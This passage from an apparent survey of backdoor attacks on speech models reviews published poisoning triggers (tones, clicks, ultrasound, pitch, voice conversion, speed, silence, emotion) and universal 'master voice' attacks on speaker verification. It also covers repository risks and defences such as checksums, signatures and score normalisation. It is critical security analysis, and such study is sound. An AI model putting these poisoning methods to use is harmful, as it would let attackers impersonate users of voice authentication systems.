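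Huang and colleagues assume a much more powerful attacker, who can read and change the training data, direct the training, and replace the model in a repository or behind a company's online service. The attacker can also add the trigger to clients' recordings as they arrive. Anyone with that much access to a live service could probably just change its answers, so a backdoor would be useful mainly for staying hidden or for keeping some influence after losing access.

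Their own results suggest that an attacker does not need most of this power, at least for keyword spotting. With three triggers and ordinary training, their attack on CAM++ succeeded 97.1% of the time using 1,350 altered recordings, about 2% of the collection. Directing the training raised the success rate to 98.2% with the same number of recordings. On ERes2Net, it reduced the number of altered recordings from 1,200 to 900 and raised the success rate from 98.8% to 99.7%. Someone who could only poison the data would have done nearly as well if the victim trained on the altered recordings in those proportions.

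### Malicious files and malicious weights

A downloaded model may contain code that attacks the engineer's computer or weights that hide a backdoor, and checking for one reveals little about the other. Many older models use a file format called pickle, which can include instructions that the computer runs when it loads the file. Hugging Face scans pickle files and lists the software components that they call. For Microsoft's *wavlm-base-sv*, a speaker verification model, the scan found three, including one that rebuilds arrays of numbers and one that stores items in order, both of which are routine.

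A scan like this can detect code in a file that would run other programs, but it can't detect a backdoor in the weights, because poisoned weights load as ordinary numbers. Newer formats that store only numbers remove the risk of malicious code, but a model saved in one can still contain a backdoor.

The best-known incidents on model repositories involve harmful code. In February 2024 the security firm JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained such code, including one that could give a remote party control of the computer that loaded it. Security firms are most likely to find harmful code because their scanners look for it.

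Taking over an account is a more direct way to poison a model's weights. In December 2023 another firm, Lasso Security, reported more than 1,500 exposed Hugging Face access tokens, secret strings that let software act on behalf of an account. Hundreds of them carried permission to change files. An attacker who found one of these first could have replaced a trusted organisation's model at its usual address. Lasso's report described an opportunity for poisoning, and neither firm reported a backdoor in the weights of a speech model.

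### What can checksums, signatures and provenance records establish?

A checksum is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. With SHA-256, a common method, changing a single weight gives a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. *ECAPA-TDNN speaker verification*, from the software project Astrolabos, describes a copy of SpeechBrain's encoder converted to another file format. The project's voice program stops with an error if the downloaded copy doesn't match the expected checksum, so an intruder who replaced the file on Hugging Face would also have to change the program. A checksum that appears only on the download page gives much less protection, because whoever can replace the file can probably edit the page.

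A matching checksum shows that two files are identical, but it does not show whether the first one was clean. Nor can checksums confirm that a converted model has the same weights as its source, because conversion produces a new file. Astrolabos states that it did not retrain SpeechBrain's encoder or change any weights, but its converted file has a different checksum. To confirm the claim, an engineer would have to repeat the conversion or compare the weights directly. Comparing the two models' outputs on ordinary speech would not be enough. Astrolabos itself advises anyone choosing a model to use the original.

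A digital signature adds evidence about who approved a file. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. If SpeechBrain signed its models, the company building the voice login could reject a stranger's altered copy of ECAPA-TDNN, or a replacement from someone who had stolen SpeechBrain's account password but not its signing key. A signature would not help if SpeechBrain's own training data contained poisoned recordings, because SpeechBrain would sign the backdoored model without knowing about the backdoor.

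Provenance records describe where a model came from, including its parent model, its training data and the program that trained it. Hugging Face displays part of this information as a "model tree". The tree for moorlee's voice classifier, *gender-voice-classifier-ecapa*, lists SpeechBrain's encoder as its base. The tree for Facebook's *HuBERT base ls960* listed 73 fine-tuned versions in January 2025. If someone discovered a backdoor in HuBERT, investigators could use this list to find published models to check, but it would not include private models that companies had built.

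Records of a model's origin and licence are only as reliable as the people who write them. Vokra, which converts speaker encoders to its own format, stores these details in the model file and generates the public page from the same data. The page and the file therefore agree, but a dishonest person converting a model could put the same false details in both.

Even an accurate record of a model's training data may list more audio than anyone could check by ear. WavLM was trained on three collections that would take almost eleven years to play. According to Microsoft, Whisper's large version was trained on 5 million hours of audio, or about 570 years, and an earlier Whisper model labeled 4 million of those hours. A complete record of the newer model would also have to cover the older model's training.

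## Can one trigger pass as people the attacker has never heard?

An attacker who knows none of a service's future customers could try extending the *BadNets* method by adding the same tone to some recordings of every speaker in the training data and leaving the labels alone. The attacker would hope that the encoder learns to treat the tone as anybody's voice. Zhai and colleagues argued that this would either fail or break the model. Training teaches the encoder to keep speakers apart, and while it does so, it can't link the tone to all of them. Linking the tone to all of them would mean moving the speakers together, and the encoder could then no longer tell them apart.

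Guo and colleagues tried the method and found that the tone's embedding was close to that of one speaker, speaker 9 in their plot, and that the tone had little effect on the others. They trace the failure to two conflicts during training. First, the tone appears under a different speaker's label each time, so training pulls it towards one speaker and then another while also pushing those speakers apart. Second, the tone is included in each speaker's average embedding, which shifts the average away from the speaker's ordinary speech, so genuine recordings match it less well.

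Fortier and colleagues found the same problem in speaker identification when they used a single clicking sound to target 20 different speakers. On average, the model labeled a recording with the click as the intended target only 5.08% of the time, and as one of the other 19 targets 94.71% of the time. It had learned to associate the click with the group of targets, but the click didn't indicate which one the attacker wanted. When the team gave each target a different click, the average success rate rose to 75.40%.

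### One trigger for each group of voices

Zhai and colleagues made the task easier by using a clean encoder to form 20 groups of similar voices, each with its own quiet tone as the trigger. A trigger then has to stay close only to people who already sound alike. The attacker hopes that whoever enrols later will resemble one of the groups, and plays all the triggers in turn.

The team tested this on two older encoder designs, the d-vector and the x-vector, using two speech datasets. TIMIT contains high-quality recordings of 630 people reading ten sentences each. The other was a sample of 500 speakers from VoxCeleb, whose YouTube clips are much noisier. The poisoning rate was 15% throughout. Each cell below gives the equal error rate, as Zhai and colleagues use the term, followed by the attack success rate.

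| Encoder and data | Clean model | Same tone for every speaker | One tone for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-vector, TIMIT | 4.3% / 2.5% | 7.7% / 0.0% | 5.3% / 63.5% |
| x-vector, TIMIT | 3.1% / 0.0% | 4.0% / 0.0% | 4.0% / 47.3% |
| d-vector, VoxCeleb | 12.0% / 4.0% | 21.1% / 99.5% | 13.0% / 52.0% |
| x-vector, VoxCeleb | 11.3% / 0.8% | 19.7% / 2.5% | 15.7% / 45.0% |

The shared tone, *BadNets* adapted to verification, worked in one case out of four. The d-vector encoder trained on VoxCeleb accepted it in 99.5% of enrolments, but its equal error rate rose from 12.0% to 21.1%. It accepted the tone because it had become bad at telling speakers apart, and a developer who compared it with a clean model would probably have rejected it. The x-vector encoder lost almost as much accuracy on the same data but accepted the tone only 2.5% of the time, so degrading an encoder doesn't guarantee that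 the trigger will work.

With a tone for each group, the attack succeeded in 45.0% to 63.5% of enrolments. The equal error rate rose by about one percentage point in three cases and by 4.4 points in the fourth. A clean model accepted the tones in at most 4.0% of enrolments, so nearly all of the attack's success came from the poisoning.

However, Zhai and colleagues counted an enrolment as a success if any of the 20 triggers passed. If only one trigger passed for each vulnerable speaker, then even in the best case, 63.5%, a trigger picked at random would pass 63.5 / 20 = 3.2% of the time. A service that allowed three attempts would let the attacker in about 9.5% of the time and would record many failed calls. The true figure could be higher, because several triggers may have passed for some speakers.

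Playing every trigger also takes a long time. Guo and colleagues estimate four minutes for 40 six-second triggers. The 20 triggers in the main experiments would take two minutes, which would still be unusual input to a bank's system. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* makes the same criticism. Zhai and colleagues found that using more groups generally raised the success rate without much effect on ordinary accuracy, but each extra group adds another trigger to play.

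The method may not work on larger collections either. Fortier and colleagues report that it failed on VoxCeleb2, which has 5,994 training speakers, but they give no figures. It failed possibly because a group drawn from thousands of people contains a wider range of voices, so each trigger has, on a smaller scale, the same problem that made the single tone fail.

### One person whom the system accepts as anyone

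A trigger that worked on its own would be far more useful to an attacker. The idea first appeared in face recognition. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) trained a network to accept one person's face as a match for anyone else's in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*. (This Guo is not the lead author of *MasterKey*.) The attack worked on people absent from the training data, even when the attacker had altered only 1% of the training pairs.

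Their verifier was a Siamese network, which has two branches with the same weights, one for each picture. The network measured the difference between the branches' outputs, and further trained layers turned that difference into a yes or a no. This design makes a universal match fairly easy to learn. For example, the branches could learn a feature that is large only for the attacker's face. The difference in that feature would then be large whoever the other person was, and the last layers could learn to output yes whenever it was large.

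A verifier that compares embeddings by cosine similarity has no such layers after the comparison, so a sound can pass as everyone only if its embedding lies close to everyone's voiceprint. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023) attempted this in *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network*, using an attacker's own voice as the trigger. They assume the attacker knows the model and controls the data and the training, as a company that trains models for others might.

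The experiments compared two ways to plant the backdoor in a d-vector encoder. One changed only the data, replacing some recordings of other speakers with recordings of the attacker. The other also changed the training objective to reward similarity between the attacker's voice and each speaker's average embedding.

With the added reward, the attack success rate was 87.8–92.0% on TIMIT and 74.8–87.4% on VoxCeleb, depending on how the team selected the attacker's recordings. With altered data alone, it was 10.2–36.1% on TIMIT and 15.5–22.1% on VoxCeleb. Zhao and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the same conflict that makes the single tone fail. When the attacker's recordings appear under different speakers' labels, the training objective pushes them away from one another. Adding the reward avoids this, but an attacker who can only publish a poisoned dataset can't do so.

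These success rates also need a better baseline. Zhao and colleagues count a success if at least one of several queries passes, and their tests used ten recordings of the attacker. Their figures for a clean model, including acceptance rates of 2.5% and 4.0%, are identical to those of Zhai and colleagues, who played tones. A clean encoder is much more likely to accept a human voice. If each recording by a stranger has a 12% chance of passing, which is roughly what an equal error rate of 12.0% implies, then ten independent attempts succeed at least once with probability

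1 − 0.88¹⁰ = 0.72

On TIMIT, where each recording has a 4.3% chance of being accepted, the result is 36%. Recordings of one person are not independent, so the real baselines would be lower. Still, the results from altered data alone could be no better than a stranger would get by chance, and the 74.8% on VoxCeleb might not be much better. The most convincing result is from a version where the attacker trained the model on copies of one recording and then played that same recording. Repeating a recording should not make it more likely to be accepted, so a clean model would accept it about 12% of the time on VoxCeleb, but the altered model accepted it 83.1% of the time.

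### Why an average voice can match many people

Biometrics researchers had a name for such a sound long before these attacks. *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems* (2009) calls a sample a "wolf" if the system accepts it unusually often, and a "universal wolf" if the system accepts it as every user. A system with a low false acceptance rate can still have a universal wolf, because the rate is an average over many samples and one exceptional sample hardly affects it.

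Some simple geometry shows where to look for one. Suppose that n speakers have embeddings e₁ to eₙ, each of length 1, and that every pair has the same cosine similarity r. Let a be their sum, which points in the same direction as their average. Multiplying any one embedding by a gives 1 for its match with itself and r for each of the other n − 1 speakers:

e₁ · a = 1 + (n − 1)r

The squared length of a is the total of n such products, or n(1 + (n − 1)r). Dividing the product by the length gives the cosine similarity between the average and each speaker:

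cosine = √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

For three speakers with r = 0.5, the average's similarity to each speaker is √(2/3), or about 0.82. The three embeddings are 60 degrees apart, like the legs of a tripod, and their average points down the middle, about 35 degrees from each. At a threshold of 0.75, the system can tell the three speakers apart, because their similarity to one another is only 0.5, but it accepts the average as each of them.

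The match weakens as the number of speakers grows:

| Number of speakers | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| No limit | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

As the group grows, the formula approaches √r, which is greater than r when r is between 0 and 1. A threshold between r and √r therefore tells all the speakers apart but still accepts their average as every one of them. At a threshold of 0.75, the average passes for up to seven speakers when r = 0.5, and for any number of speakers when r is above about 0.56.

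Real voices are not evenly spaced, and a good encoder may keep them further apart than this. *Residual Information in Deep Speaker Embedding Architectures* (2023) measured similarities between speakers with a version of ECAPA-TDNN from NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit. The closest two speakers had a cosine similarity of 0.42. Even if every pair in a large group were that close, the group's average embedding would have a similarity of only 0.65 with each person's.

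An average of embeddings is only a list of numbers, so an attacker also needs a sound that the encoder maps close to it. Marras, Korus and colleagues (2022), in *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*, found such sounds without poisoning anything. They repeatedly adjusted a recording to raise its mean similarity to a sample population, then tested it on people outside that sample. With the threshold set to let only 1% of ordinary impostors pass, the resulting "master voices" matched on average 69% of the women and 38% of the men. Marras and colleagues attribute the gap between the sexes to an accidental bias in the encoders.

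Their attack relies on weaknesses that an encoder already has, so an average-voice trigger may match some people before any poisoning.

### What did *MasterKey* add?

*MasterKey* combines the average voice with poisoning. Guo and colleagues used their own encoder in place of the victim's to find the point with the smallest typical distance to all the training speakers' averages. They then produced synthetic speech with roughly that embedding and added it to every speaker's data. A trigger that starts near the middle needs to move less than a tone that starts far from all the voices. It also shifts each speaker's average less from that speaker's ordinary recordings.

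The attack relies on unseen speakers' voices resembling those in the training data. Guo and colleagues checked this by finding each unseen speaker's closest match in a public collection. The average similarity of these matches was about 0.5 when the collection held 100 speakers and more than 0.7 when it held 900. So a trigger that matches most people in a large collection has a fair chance of matching someone who enrols later.

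For the main test, they fine-tuned the weights of six pre-trained encoders on data with a poisoning rate of 15%. They then enrolled 310 people whose voices were not used in the training or poisoning. They repeated the fine-tuning with two objectives, one that compares embeddings directly and one that classifies training speakers. The first three columns of figures give attack success rates, and the last column lists the equal error rates of the same three models in the same order.

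| Encoder | Success before poisoning | Success after poisoning, comparing embeddings | Success after poisoning, classifying speakers | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA | 64.1% | 79.6% | 70.7% | 5.56%, 9.63%, 12.4% |
| VGG-M | 52.2% | 87.5% | 100% | 9.37%, 8.46%, 11.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.68% | 78.3% | 75.5% | 6.37%, 8.7%, 9.3% |
| D-Vector | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4.75%, 5.67%, 10.6% |
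| AERT | 0% | 77.8% | 72.1% | 11.3%, 7.5%, 16.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 0% | 72.4% | 74.1% | 7.83%, 6.8%, 9.1% |

The 100% attack success rate in the abstract holds only for D-Vector and for VGG-M with one of the two objectives. The other results range from 70.7% to 87.5%, which is still high for a single short recording that the attacker made without hearing any of the victims. For D-Vector, ResNet-34 and AERT, the clean encoder never accepted the trigger as anyone's voice, which is good evidence that poisoning changed those models.

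The evidence is much weaker for ECAPA, the most widely used encoder of the six in current research. The clean encoder accepted the trigger for about 199 of the 310 enrolled people (64.1%), and the poisoned encoder for about 247 (79.6%). Anyone with the recording could therefore have achieved most of the apparent success on ECAPA without poisoning, which added about 48 people, or about 20 with the classification objective. VGG-M accepted the trigger for 52.2% before poisoning and 87.5% afterwards, a larger gain but from a high starting point. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger can be dangerous to some clean models.

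The experiment also lacks control encoders fine-tuned in the same way on clean data. Three of the six encoders had a lower equal error rate after poisoning with the first objective. Poisoning is unlikely to make an encoder more accurate, so the fine-tuning probably changed these models a good deal. Without the controls, it is hard to tell how much of the rise from 5.56% to 9.63% on ECAPA came from the poisoned recordings. The same doubt applies, to a lesser extent, to the success rates, because fine-tuning on any data can change how close together an encoder places its embeddings.

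Guo and colleagues also compare *MasterKey* with earlier attacks on D-Vector, where their own method works best. They say they reproduced those attacks, but their TIMIT figures for the clean model, the shared tone and the grouped tones match, to the decimal place, the ones Zhai and colleagues published. Their grouped-tone figures for LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, are identical to Zhai and colleagues' figures for VoxCeleb. It is therefore unclear how much of the comparison was a new test.

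The words in the trigger made almost no difference. D-Vector models poisoned with five different sentences accepted their triggers as 98.4% to 100% of speakers. A model poisoned with one sentence also responded to other sentences in the same artificial voice, with a median similarity of about 0.8 to the enrolled speakers. The backdoor seems to depend on the voice's position among the embeddings rather than on a particular recording. A defender could also look for the poisoned recordings near that position, as Guo and colleagues point out.

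### How much poisoned data does it need?

At lower poisoning rates, the results depend heavily on the encoder. The attack on D-Vector succeeded completely at a 15% poisoning rate but failed completely below 9%. ResNet-50 and AERT accepted the trigger for about 80% of speakers at the 15% rate and still did so for around 40% at 1%.

The clean VGG-M model already accepted the trigger for 52.2% of speakers. After poisoning, the success rate ranged from 43% to 87.5% depending on the poisoning rate, so at its lowest it was below that of the clean model. Guo and colleagues write that a 1% poisoning rate gave more than 40% success on three of the four models they tested, but for VGG-M, a success rate just above 40% would not be evidence of a backdoor.

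The attacker must also poison recordings from enough of the training speakers. When Guo and colleagues poisoned recordings from fewer than 75% of them, the attack on D-Vector failed completely, while its success against the other encoders fell more gradually. In a separate test, they fine-tuned an encoder on poisoned TIMIT data and enrolled 921 people from LibriSpeech.

| Speakers in the poisoned data | LibriSpeech speakers matched | Mean similarity to the trigger |
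|---|---|---|
| 100 | 201 of 921 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 245 of 921 | 0.71 |
| 300 | 862 of 921 | 0.85 |
| 400 | 921 of 921 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 921 of 921 | 0.92 |

Part of the jump between 200 and 300 speakers comes from the threshold of 0.75. With 200 speakers, the median similarity was 0.71, so a threshold of 0.70 would have let the attacker pass as more than half of the enrolled people instead of 27%.

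### Is 0.75 a fair threshold?

Software makers choose very different default thresholds for their encoders. SpeechBrain's verifier, whose documentation example uses ECAPA-TDNN, accepts a match above 0.25 (Rouhe, Plantinga and colleagues, *speechbrain.inference.speaker module*). The default in NVIDIA's *NeMo Speaker Recognition API* is 0.7, and Microsoft's WavLM example uses 0.86. *Residual Information in Deep Speaker Embedding Architectures* reports that recordings of the same person had an average similarity of only about 0.66 with NVIDIA's ECAPA-TDNN, so a threshold of 0.75 would reject many genuine users of that model.

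In the post *Using spkrec-xvect-voxceleb For Verification (All Comparisons Scores Are High)*, a developer reported that a public x-vector model gave two different speakers a similarity score of 0.993 and two recordings of the same speaker 0.998. With a threshold of 0.75, that system would accept any speaker as any other, even without a backdoor.

The choice of threshold affects whether the attack works. An encoder that gives different speakers a similarity of 0.7 and recordings of the same speaker 0.95 distinguishes people well and could have a low equal error rate. The average voice would have a similarity of about 0.84 with everyone, so it would pass at a threshold of 0.75. It would fail at 0.85, which would still admit the genuine users.

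Guo and colleagues report each encoder's equal error rate at that encoder's own threshold, but they report the trigger's success rate at a threshold of 0.75. The two figures therefore may not describe the same working system. A fairer test would set a separate threshold for each encoder, as Marras and colleagues did when they fixed the false acceptance rate at 1%, and then compare the trigger with ordinary strangers at that threshold. Until someone runs such a test, the 79.6% success rate on poisoned ECAPA can't show how often the trigger would fool a well-adjusted service.

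Many systems also adjust the similarity before comparing it with a threshold. The paper that introduced the encoder, *ECAPA-TDNN* (2020), used a common adjustment that takes account of how each voice scores against a group of other people. *STC speaker recognition systems for the NIST SRE 2021* (2021) gives the formula:

adjusted score = (S − μ₁) / σ₁ + (S − μ₂) / σ₂

Here S is the similarity between the two recordings. For each recording, μ is its mean similarity to the best-matching members of the group, and σ is the standard deviation of those similarities. Suppose a call from Anna and a universal trigger both score 0.80 against her voiceprint, and σ is always 0.1. Anna's call and her voiceprint each have a mean of 0.50 against other people, so her adjusted score is 3 + 3 = 6. The trigger resembles everybody, so its mean is 0.80 and its adjusted score is only 0 + 3 = 3. A system with a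 threshold between 3 and 6 would accept Anna and reject the trigger.

A simpler adjustment subtracts the average embedding from every recording before the comparison. *The SpeakIn Speaker Verification System for Far-Field Speaker Verification Challenge 2022* (2022) describes a system that subtracted an average taken over 40,000 recordings. This removes the direction that all the voices share, which an attack with an average voice depends on. Neither adjustment was designed to stop a backdoor, and Guo and colleagues evaluated their attack on unadjusted similarities. An encoder that an attacker has altered might also behave differently from this simple example.

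### Can many triggers replace a universal one?

In 2025, Fortier and colleagues instead gave each target its own trigger. They first attacked an ECAPA-TDNN speaker identification model trained on VoxCeleb2, using clicks from everyday objects such as pens and keyboards as triggers. With one target, the model assigned the target's label to 97.49% of recordings containing the click, although the attacker had altered only 0.85% of the training segments.

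The team then targeted up to 50 speakers at once, which required altering 16.63% of the segments. The 95.04% success rate in the abstract is for the best of those 50 targets in one experiment. The average in that experiment was 68.92%, and the lowest was 54.34%. Accuracy on ordinary recordings fell by at most 1.12 percentage points, from 92.17% to 91.05%.

They next tried the attack on speaker verification, with 1,211 enrolled people who were not in the training data. For each of 20 training speakers who already had a trigger, they found the enrolled person with the most similar voice and tried to pass as that person. The similarities ranged from 0.33 to 0.73, and success rates were mostly below 20%.

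A rough calculation suggests that different voices were only part of the problem. The clean verifier had an equal error rate of 2.38%, and if strangers pass at about that rate, an average training speaker would pass as about 29 of the 1,211 enrolled people without any trigger. Many of the 20 targets could probably have passed as their closest match without one too, yet the triggers usually failed. The click seems to have moved a recording only part of the way towards the target's voice. That can be enough in identification, where the target's score only has to be higher than everyone else's, but in verification the embedding must come within a fixed distance of the voiceprint.

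Fortier and colleagues also tested the best possible case for the attacker. They compared all 1,211 enrolled people with all 5,994 training speakers, picked the 20 closest pairs, and trained a new model with triggers for the training speakers in those pairs. The similarities now ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. Several attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time when the similarity was above 0.80, but others failed even with very similar voices. Given a value as high as 0.98, some pairs may have been the same person under two names, which the team does not discuss.

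Such pairs are rare. For most enrolled people, the closest match in the training data had a similarity between 0.50 and 0.70, and the attack did much worse in that range. Fortier and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on the assumption behind grouped triggers, which is that a stranger will usually be close enough to someone in the training data. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* describes a similar decline in an attack that used voice conversion, which succeeded 99.94% of the time at a 1% poisoning rate but far less often when the voices in training and testing did not match.

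An attacker who had the recording needed to find such a pair in advance could try cloning the victim's voice instead.

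## What sounds and speech traits can act as triggers?

Besides the clicks that Fortier and colleagues used, researchers have added other noises to recordings and altered the speech itself by changing its pitch, voice, speed or emotion. Nearly all of these experiments attack keyword spotting or speaker identification, where the missing-label problem does not arise. A high success rate in them therefore does not mean that the same trigger would get a stranger past a speaker verifier.

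### Why can a classifier learn an irrelevant sound?

Training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people would consider it relevant. Suppose an attacker gives the target label to A recordings that share some trait, while B untouched recordings have the same trait and keep other labels. Among all the recordings with the trait,

share with the target label = A / (A + B)

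A good trigger is consistent across the altered recordings and rare in the others. It does not have to be loud or even audible. If 200 altered recordings contain a tone that occurs nowhere else, every recording with the tone is altered, and the tone predicts the label perfectly. If the trait is slow speech and 1,800 unaltered recordings are also slow, only 10% of the slow recordings are altered, so slowness predicts the label poorly.

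### Added sounds

*Can You Hear It?* (Koffas, Conti and colleagues, 2021) used a pulse of ultrasound as the trigger, above the limit of human hearing at about 20,000 cycles a second. The attack targeted keyword spotters trained on ten-word and 30-word versions of Speech Commands, a public collection of one-second recordings of single words. Two of the three models were convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns in a spectrogram much as an image classifier does in a picture. On these, the attack success rate could exceed 99% with less than 0.5% of the training data altered.

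The smaller convolutional network remained about as accurate on ordinary commands as before. The larger one's accuracy on the 30-word version fell from 95.1% to 93.5% with 80 altered recordings, although the results varied a good deal between runs. The third model was harder to attack. It was an LSTM, a network that reads a recording in order and stores information about what came earlier. It also had an attention layer, which gives more weight to some moments than others. Koffas and colleagues found that this layer did not pick out a short pulse even after training with 200 altered recordings.

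Ultrasound has a more basic limitation. A digital recording can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate:

highest frequency = sampling rate / 2

Audio sampled 16,000 times a second can only represent frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, so an ultrasonic pulse never reaches the classifier. An ultrasonic trigger needs more than 40,000 samples a second, a rate that some public speech services accept but few speech models use. Even at that rate, a filter that removes high frequencies would stop the attack.

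The experiment probably favoured the attacker too. Speech Commands contains recordings at 16,000 samples a second, and the team converted them to 44,100 to make room for the pulse. Conversion can't restore sounds that the original recordings lacked, so the files without the pulse contained nothing above 8,000 cycles a second, and B in the formula above was zero. Recordings made at the higher rate would contain some noise in that range.

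Some triggers are audible sounds in the same frequency range as speech. In 2022, Shi and colleagues designed a short noise that works wherever it falls in a recording, so the attacker doesn't have to time it. *Fake the Real* (Ye, Mao and colleagues) describes this noise as natural birdsong. Also in 2022, Liu and colleagues used ambient sounds such as music and everyday noise. *VSVC* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls their attack passive and opportunistic, because a sound in the victim's surroundings can set off the backdoor without any action by the attacker.

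People nearby can hear a trigger such as birdsong or music, but have little reason to find it suspicious. But a common sound may set off the backdoor when the attacker doesn't want it to, or occur in so many unpoisoned training recordings that the classifier doesn't learn to link it to the target. *VSVC* notes that it is difficult to choose a suitable sound and where to put it.

Later teams reproduced both attacks to compare them with their own. In their tests on the same keyword spotters, the short noise succeeded 94.8–96.5% of the time and the ambient sound 92.1–94.3%. In speaker identification, the ambient sound succeeded 96.4–99.5% of the time.

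### Pitch, and features spread across a recording

A click or pulse affects only part of a recording, while a change of pitch affects every frame that contains voiced speech. *PBSM* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combines both by raising the pitch of the whole recording and hiding a very brief, loud burst beside the loudest part of the word. The word makes the burst harder to hear, an effect called sound masking. Both changes lie within the ordinary frequency range of speech recordings, so the trigger works at 16,000 samples a second.

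In tests of three keyword spotters on 23,682 Speech Commands recordings of ten words, altering less than 1% of the training data produced an average attack success rate close to 90%. Accuracy on ordinary commands changed by an average of 0.64 percentage points.

*PBSM* also tests the two parts of the trigger, the burst and the raised pitch, separately. On a plain convolutional network, the burst worked better. On a network with an LSTM layer, the raised pitch worked better, and the burst was almost useless at low poisoning rates. The paper's explanation is that a convolutional network is good at finding a distinctive spot in the spectrogram, while an LSTM is better at following features that persist over time.

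The result for the third network, ResNet18, fits this explanation. ResNet18 averages its features over the whole recording before assigning a label, which dilutes a short burst but leaves an overall change of pitch intact. The pitch trigger worked at low poisoning rates, while bursts and ultrasound worked only when the researchers altered more recordings. The three networks also differ in other ways, so the experiment can't show that averaging is the only reason.

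### A different voice

Timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices speaking at the same pitch, is also present throughout a recording. An attacker can change it with voice conversion software, which keeps the words but replaces the voice. *VSVC* used this method on the same ten keywords, converting some recordings to one chosen voice and giving them all the target label. The average attack success rate across four networks was about 97%, with less than 1% of the data altered.

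The converted voice's advantage over ultrasound was again greatest on the LSTM. With only 50 altered recordings, it succeeded 92% of the time, 72 percentage points more than ultrasound. On two convolutional networks that are good at detecting local features, ultrasound did better at low poisoning rates. The researchers also used three voices as triggers at once, each with its own target command. Success rates were slightly lower, especially when the voices were similar and few recordings had been altered.

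Ye and colleagues tested voice conversion as a trigger in keyword spotting and speaker identification, altering 1% of the training data. The attack success rates were 99.0% and 99.4% on two keyword spotters, and 100% and 99.9% on two speaker models, SincNet and RawNet3. Accuracy on unaltered speech fell by less than one percentage point in each case.

To find out what RawNet3 had learned, they then converted speech using a different sentence from the same speaker, and the trigger still worked 92–100% of the time. Speech converted to other people's voices worked at most 12% of the time. But genuine recordings of the chosen speaker never activated the backdoor.

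The backdoor seems to depend on both the person's timbre and the traces that conversion software leaves in audio, because those genuine recordings failed to trigger it and so did other converted voices. An attacker would therefore have to run live speech through the software, and could not just hire the person whose voice it imitates. This weakens the advantage over ordinary voice cloning, because a detector of synthetic speech might flag the converted audio.

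### Speed

*Speed Master*, by Ye, Zhang and colleagues, uses slowed speech as the trigger. The speech is slowed either by playing the recording more slowly, which also lowers its pitch, or by changing its tempo, which keeps the pitch the same. The attacks targeted two speaker identification models, RawNet3 and ECAPA-TDNN, on the LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb1 datasets. Slower playback succeeded 98.9–99.6% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.6%, and the tempo change succeeded 98.7–99.6% of the time at a rate of 2%. Accuracy on ordinary recordings fell by at most 0.7 percentage points.

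The attacker had to alter more recordings for the tempo change than for the speed change, which affects pitch as well as timing and so probably gives the model more to learn from. Both changes last for the whole recording, so filters that remove a band of frequencies leave the trigger largely intact.

*Speed Master* argues that the trigger is inconspicuous because people often vary how fast they talk. But if natural slow speech activated the backdoor, people would set it off by accident. High accuracy on ordinary recordings suggests that such accidents are rare, perhaps because the models learned to recognise the marks of digital stretching as well as the slower pace. The team altered its recordings with software and did not test whether a person could activate the backdoor by speaking slowly.

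### Silence at the end

The trigger in *Evil Operation* (2023) is a piece of audio, much shorter than a syllable, added to the end of an otherwise unchanged recording. The added audio is silence in one version and a repeated part of the recording in the other. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack succeeded 98.8–99.9% of the time in speaker identification with RawNet3 and ECAPA-TDNN.

In this study, models trained on clean data gave the target label to at most 0.07% of test recordings, so poisoning accounts for virtually all of the attack's success.

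Even so short a silence may be detectable because digital silence is a run of exact zeros, which is unusual in a genuine recording. A microphone picks up faint noise even in a quiet room. RawNet3 takes the waveform itself as input, so the zeros reach the model directly. However, the trigger occupies only the end of the file, and many systems trim silence or take a fixed-length piece from each recording, which could remove it.

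### Emotion

*EmoBack* (Schoof, Conti and colleagues, 2024) used emotion in the voice as the trigger. It took real, unedited recordings of people speaking with a particular emotion and relabelled them as the target speaker, so that the model would identify anyone who spoke with that emotion as the target. The attack was tested on English and Chinese recordings, with ten speakers for each language, and on RAVDESS, a smaller English set with 24 actors.

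At a poisoning rate of 10%, ECAPA-TDNN identified speakers as the target 82.0–95.3% of the time in English and 85.5–98.9% in Chinese. An older x-vector model was harder to attack, with success rates as low as 52.4% on the English recordings. Attacks were also less successful on RAVDESS, which had only 1,440 usable recordings. On the larger datasets, neutral and sad speech were generally the best triggers, while happy and surprised speech were often less effective. Schoof and colleagues suspect that models confuse happiness with surprise because the two emotions sound alike.

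Neutral speech worked as a trigger, which raises a question about the method, because people speak neutrally much of the time and a backdoor that responded every time would hardly be useful. To reach the intended poisoning rate, the team deleted recordings with the trigger emotion until the rest made up that share of the dataset. The English set has 17,500 recordings, 3,500 for each of five emotions. Once the target speaker's own 350 neutral recordings are removed, a 10% rate requires about 1,560 relabelled neutral recordings, so the team would have deleted the other 1,590 or so.

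The deletions make the trigger much easier to learn, because without them only about half of the neutral recordings would have had the target label. These success rates apply to an attacker who can delete the victim's other recordings, which an outsider who supplies part of a dataset can't do.

The deletions also make the accuracy figures less reassuring. The team tested accuracy on recordings without the trigger, so when the trigger was neutral speech, the test excluded it. A model could score well on this test and still misidentify people whenever they spoke normally.

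### Slow changes in loudness and frequency

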